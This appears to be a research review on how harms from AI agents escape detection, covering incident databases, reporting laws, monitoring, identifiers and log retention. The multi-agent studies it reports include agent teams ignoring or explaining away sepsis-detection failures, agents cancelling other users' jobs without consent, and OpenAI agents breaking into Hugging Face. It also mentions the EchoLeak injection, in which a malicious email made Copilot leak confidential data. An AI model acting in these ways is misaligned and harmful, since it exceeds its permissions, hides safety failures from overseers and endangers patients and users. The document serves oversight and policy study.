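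The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that treated 27 of the sepsis patients and no one else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not always fare worse. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview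 had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Averaged across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

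This explanation is persuasive for the sepsis task but weaker for the recommender, where those behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The researchers also tested only Anthropic's models and used one of them to label the behaviour. Still, the results of the attempted remedies fit the explanation. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

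A company that ran such a team would have trouble finding an agent that had disobeyed its instructions, since each coder might have finished its own part correctly. An injured patient could assign responsibility more easily, because one company ran all nine agents and could answer for the result. When the agents work for different people, no single company can answer for what they do together.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this situation in 77 scenarios with up to five models. They compared one agent serving every user with a separate agent for each user. The users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar, a group food order or a computing budget. Separate agents produced worse outcomes overall in all four types of task.

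In the computing task, 4 to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and the shared budget could not cover them all, so the agents had to prioritize the most important jobs. A single shared agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. A researcher whose job did not run would probably blame the tight budget, and only someone who compared all the jobs with the best possible plan could tell how much poor coordination had worsened the result.

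More communication did not always help. At the clinic, where agents tried to book urgent patients into a full calendar, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time when they could message one another directly and 81% when they could not, though they could still read shared patient notes. Missing information was not the main obstacle either. When urgent facts arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case already had all the facts in 57% of the cases where a group of Opus 5 agents failed the patient.

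Some of these failures were easy to fix. Paliskara and colleagues raised the clinic agents' success rate from about 70% to 95% with firmer instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit. In the computing task, adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results for groups of every size. But when agents interact only because their users share a resource, there may be no one with the authority to appoint a lead.

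In the computing task, some behaviour would also be easy to blame on a particular agent. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent several times per run. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Lower scores were associated with inactivity, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as groups grew from 4 agents to 16. Agent identifiers and activity logs could show which agent cancelled a job, but not which of the 12 idle agents in a group of 16 should have acted.

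## Detecting such harm through incident reports, monitoring and records

Most public records of harm from AI are in databases of AI incidents, meaning events or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe the two best-known databases in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. In 2026, the AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, held 1,460 incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses AI to sort news reports for its monitor, which held 9,218. Few delayed or diffuse harms are likely to be recorded in either database.

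### How a harm fails to reach a database

One of the examples that Mengesha and colleagues give is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Such a case can drop out at any of six stages:

- Detection: someone has to notice the harm. An applicant who gets a refusal cannot see that people with similar finances in other postcodes got loans.
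- Attribution: someone has to recognise that an AI system caused it. The applicant may blame a loan officer or their own finances.
- Recording: a record has to exist and survive. The lender may delete its scores before anyone asks for them.
- Disclosure and reporting: the record has to reach someone who will report it. The lender has little reason to publish it, and no applicant can afford to pursue the case.
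- Capture: the database has to pick up the report. Both databases rely mainly on news, and they over-represent dramatic events reported in English.
- Scope: the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The losses compound. If half the cases passed each of the six stages, only one in 64 would reach the database, and the lender's case would probably have even lower odds. In the example, the lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

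Incident databases can exclude slow harms by definition. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden, so harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear. The OECD's definition is wider because it includes a series of events. But its software processes news in four-day windows and may treat articles published further apart as separate incidents, even when they cover one scandal that emerged over years.

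Editors of incident databases can include delayed and diffuse harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database includes the scandal, although it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. The editors also had to choose between recording one incident for the whole scandal and one for each family, and any count of incidents over time depends on that choice. The scandal was already public by then. A database that relies on public reports can record a diffuse harm after someone uncovers it, but is unlikely to reveal it in the first place.

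### What reporting laws leave out

Laws that require companies to report incidents could fill some of these gaps. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the rules as they stood in April 2026. They also built a test with eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten cases.

Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single image might score 2 or 3 on their severity scale, where 5 is catastrophic, while the millions of images together would score 4 or 5. A rule applied to one image at a time would therefore miss the extent of the harm. But when they applied the scale's detailed descriptions to the whole case, it scored 3 in several categories, and they had no way to combine those scores.

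According to Gomez and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, is framed around "a single incident" and does not provide for adding related incidents together. The EU AI Act recognises that risks can spread at scale but does not put pattern detection into practice. The Act's list of serious incidents, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Bias in a hiring agent might qualify, but the company could report it only after finding it.

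The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) offers a better model. It requires financial firms to combine related technology incidents that share a root cause. One of the thresholds for a major incident is 100,000 affected clients, so thirty related faults that each affect 5,000 different clients would pass it when combined. This works because a firm notices and records each small fault. Biased hiring produces no recorded faults to combine, because a single rejection does not look like an incident.

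Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end. An incident reporting system would raise alerts constantly if it counted these as incidents, and would miss them if it did not. They propose copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would have to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, before setting tolerances. This would suit a harm that is getting worse. But a hiring agent that has been biased since its first day would show no change from its own baseline, so regulators would also need an outside standard, such as equal pass rates for equally qualified groups.

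Few companies have to report AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws specifically requiring such reports. New York's law takes effect in 2027, and both American laws cover only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to pool or publish them, a serious weakness for detecting diffuse harm.

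Work on agents has a similar gap. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, analysed what can go wrong when agents interact but excluded "diffuse societal impacts". It acknowledges that people can gradually lose control over their lives even if each transfer of a decision from a person to an agent looks reasonable. Such losses are not economic, so companies that assess only their own business risks will tend to overlook them.

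### Separating harm per use from growth in use

Reported incidents can increase because AI has become more harmful, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes by estimating both the harm and the exposure, meaning the opportunities for that harm to occur. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use.

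They applied this to conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | about 1.7 times as many |
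| Harmful share (harm per use) | 60% | 33% | down by about 44% |

By these estimates, the share of chatbot conversations that were harmful fell, but the total number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Someone relying on those entries would have seen a sixfold increase and missed both the falling rate and nearly all of the harmful conversations.

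The totals are rough. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI, and the researchers assumed that other chatbots' users behave similarly. They took the harmful share from OpenAI's tests of its models on deliberately challenging conversations, which could overstate the rate in ordinary ones. The trend is more reliable than the totals if the errors were similar in both years, but the researchers' simulation still gave only a 58.6% chance that use had risen while harm per use fell, and a 31.6% chance that the trend was too uncertain to classify.

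The method also depends on companies' willingness to publish figures. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the data were too poor to support a conclusion. The method measures only harms that someone has thought to count, so it will not reveal new ways that agents hurt people.

### Agent identifiers

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues assess three measures that could supply missing information about agents: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows that an interaction involves an agent. It may also specify which agent and include details such as the agent's developer, deployer, user and goals.

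Agent identifiers would help with diffuse harm mainly by giving a better measure of exposure. Governments could learn how many hiring decisions involve agents, and if the identifiers named the underlying model, researchers could group decisions from many employers that use the same one. They would still need to know who got the jobs and which groups the applicants belonged to. For delayed harm, someone must store the identifier with the decision after the interaction ends, so that an investigator can still find it three years later.

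Even a conspicuous event can currently be hard to trace. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations. The attack traffic offered no standard way to identify OpenAI, so the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. A rejected job applicant trying to trace a harm has far less information than either company had.

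### Real-time monitoring

Real-time monitoring uses automated checks to flag or block an agent's actions as they happen, so it can catch only problems that are recognisable at once, such as a leaked password or a payment above a limit. It could still prevent a delayed harm whose cause is already known. For example, a property company could block its agent from cancelling roof inspections, but no such rule would catch a biased rejection.

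Monitoring can detect more harm when it combines signals from many agents. Chan and colleagues suggest watching for correlated price movements, which might indicate that agents are colluding. Prices can also move together for other reasons, as when rents rise across a city because more people want to live there. When the agents belong to different companies, someone also has to persuade those companies to share data.

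Reviewing cases separately can miss harm even inside one well-equipped company. Suppose a company's coding agent completes 70% of the tasks from one group of customers but only 60% of equally difficult tasks from another. A reviewer who sees one unfinished task will probably take it for an ordinary failure. To see the gap, someone has to compare the two groups' results over many tasks.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* concludes that when providers and deployers cannot detect an incident, detection relies entirely on reports from the people affected. Such reports are a weak safeguard against diffuse harm, because those people often don't know that anything has happened to them.

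### Activity logs and how long to keep them

Activity logs are the most useful of the three measures for slow harm, because investigators can return to them with questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's effects may appear after it has stopped running, so its logs may have to be kept beyond that point. Investigators may also need to combine the logs of several agents. For example, a firm might replace its hiring agent every year but give each new one its predecessor's notes on what makes a good employee. If a bias grew through those notes over five years, it might be visible only to someone who read all five agents' logs together.

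Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give more detailed advice. Developers and deployers should retain:

- complete inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers;
- a history of changes to the model and to the software around it;
- details of the tools that the agent used, what it tried to do with them and any errors.

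An incident report should include the exact model version, basic information about the tools and a redacted log, while investigators could ask for more.

Their method starts from an incident and works back to its causes. This suits a case such as EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. An investigator can examine the email, the agent's reasoning and its response. With a biased hiring agent, there is no single incident to examine, and each rejection may come with a sensible explanation.

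The method could be extended to harm without a distinct event. Ezell and colleagues adopt the OECD's definition of an incident, so an investigator could treat several years of hiring as one incident. If the change history showed that the vendor updated the model in the month when a gap between two groups appeared, the investigator would have good reason to suspect the update. But someone would first have to find the gap by pooling results, so the method is unlikely to uncover a diffuse harm, although it can help to explain one that is already known.

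Keeping logs long enough is a harder problem. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They cite Anthropic, which in May 2025 kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. A slow harm prompts no investigation, so its records would be deleted on schedule. Logs kept for 30 days, for example, would be deleted long before most loan defaults appeared in credit data.

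They also suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when agents help with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. Keeping hiring and lending logs for longer would probably expose more delayed harm than any change to the form of incident reports.

### Privacy, concentrated power and agents without a deployer

Keeping agents' logs for a long time creates a serious risk of surveillance by governments or deployers. If agents handle much of a person's work, shopping and correspondence, their logs amount to a record of that person's life. Real-time monitoring avoids much of this risk because it doesn't require stored records, but nobody can look back for slow harms without them.

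Chan and colleagues propose limiting access, for instance by releasing only summary statistics or making investigators justify each request. Summary statistics may be enough to find a diffuse harm, such as a gap in pass rates across many employers. Delayed harm is harder to study while protecting privacy, because researchers often have to connect a decision with what happened to the same person years later.

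Visibility measures could also concentrate power. If banks and websites accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to accept those deployers' terms, including excessive logging. A few companies also provide most of the computing power that agents run on, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards, free software for creating identifiers, and rules that apply to businesses above a certain size instead of to personal users. Limiting the rules this way would only slightly reduce visibility into hiring, lending or rent-setting, where businesses make the decisions.

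Some agents have no deployer to keep logs, because people can download a model and run it themselves. Computing providers could require safeguards for very large operations, but diffuse harm can also come from thousands of small operations that would each escape notice. Websites and other services could require agents to provide identifiers, though an agent might avoid the check by using the service as a person would.

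Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption of these measures and concede that visibility is not sufficient. People may learn how an agent harmed them and still have no power to stop it. For example, a job applicant with proof of bias still needs an employer, regulator or court to act on it.

### What is in use in 2026

Monitoring by individual providers is the most developed measure. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, providers screen inputs and outputs in real time, run slower checks on flagged interactions and periodically review logs in bulk. The bulk reviews could in principle find diffuse harm within one company's systems if someone looks for it. Automated checks miss many incidents, even ordinary ones. In one study of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people reported 38.3% of incidents.

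Vendors keep logs that link model use to customer accounts, but Chocron and colleagues note that outsiders have no efficient way to match an agent's actions to those logs. Technical standards for agent identifiers exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted organisation to issue the credentials. They also found that methods for monitoring whole populations of agents on the open internet were at an early stage, and that no operator was able to run them.
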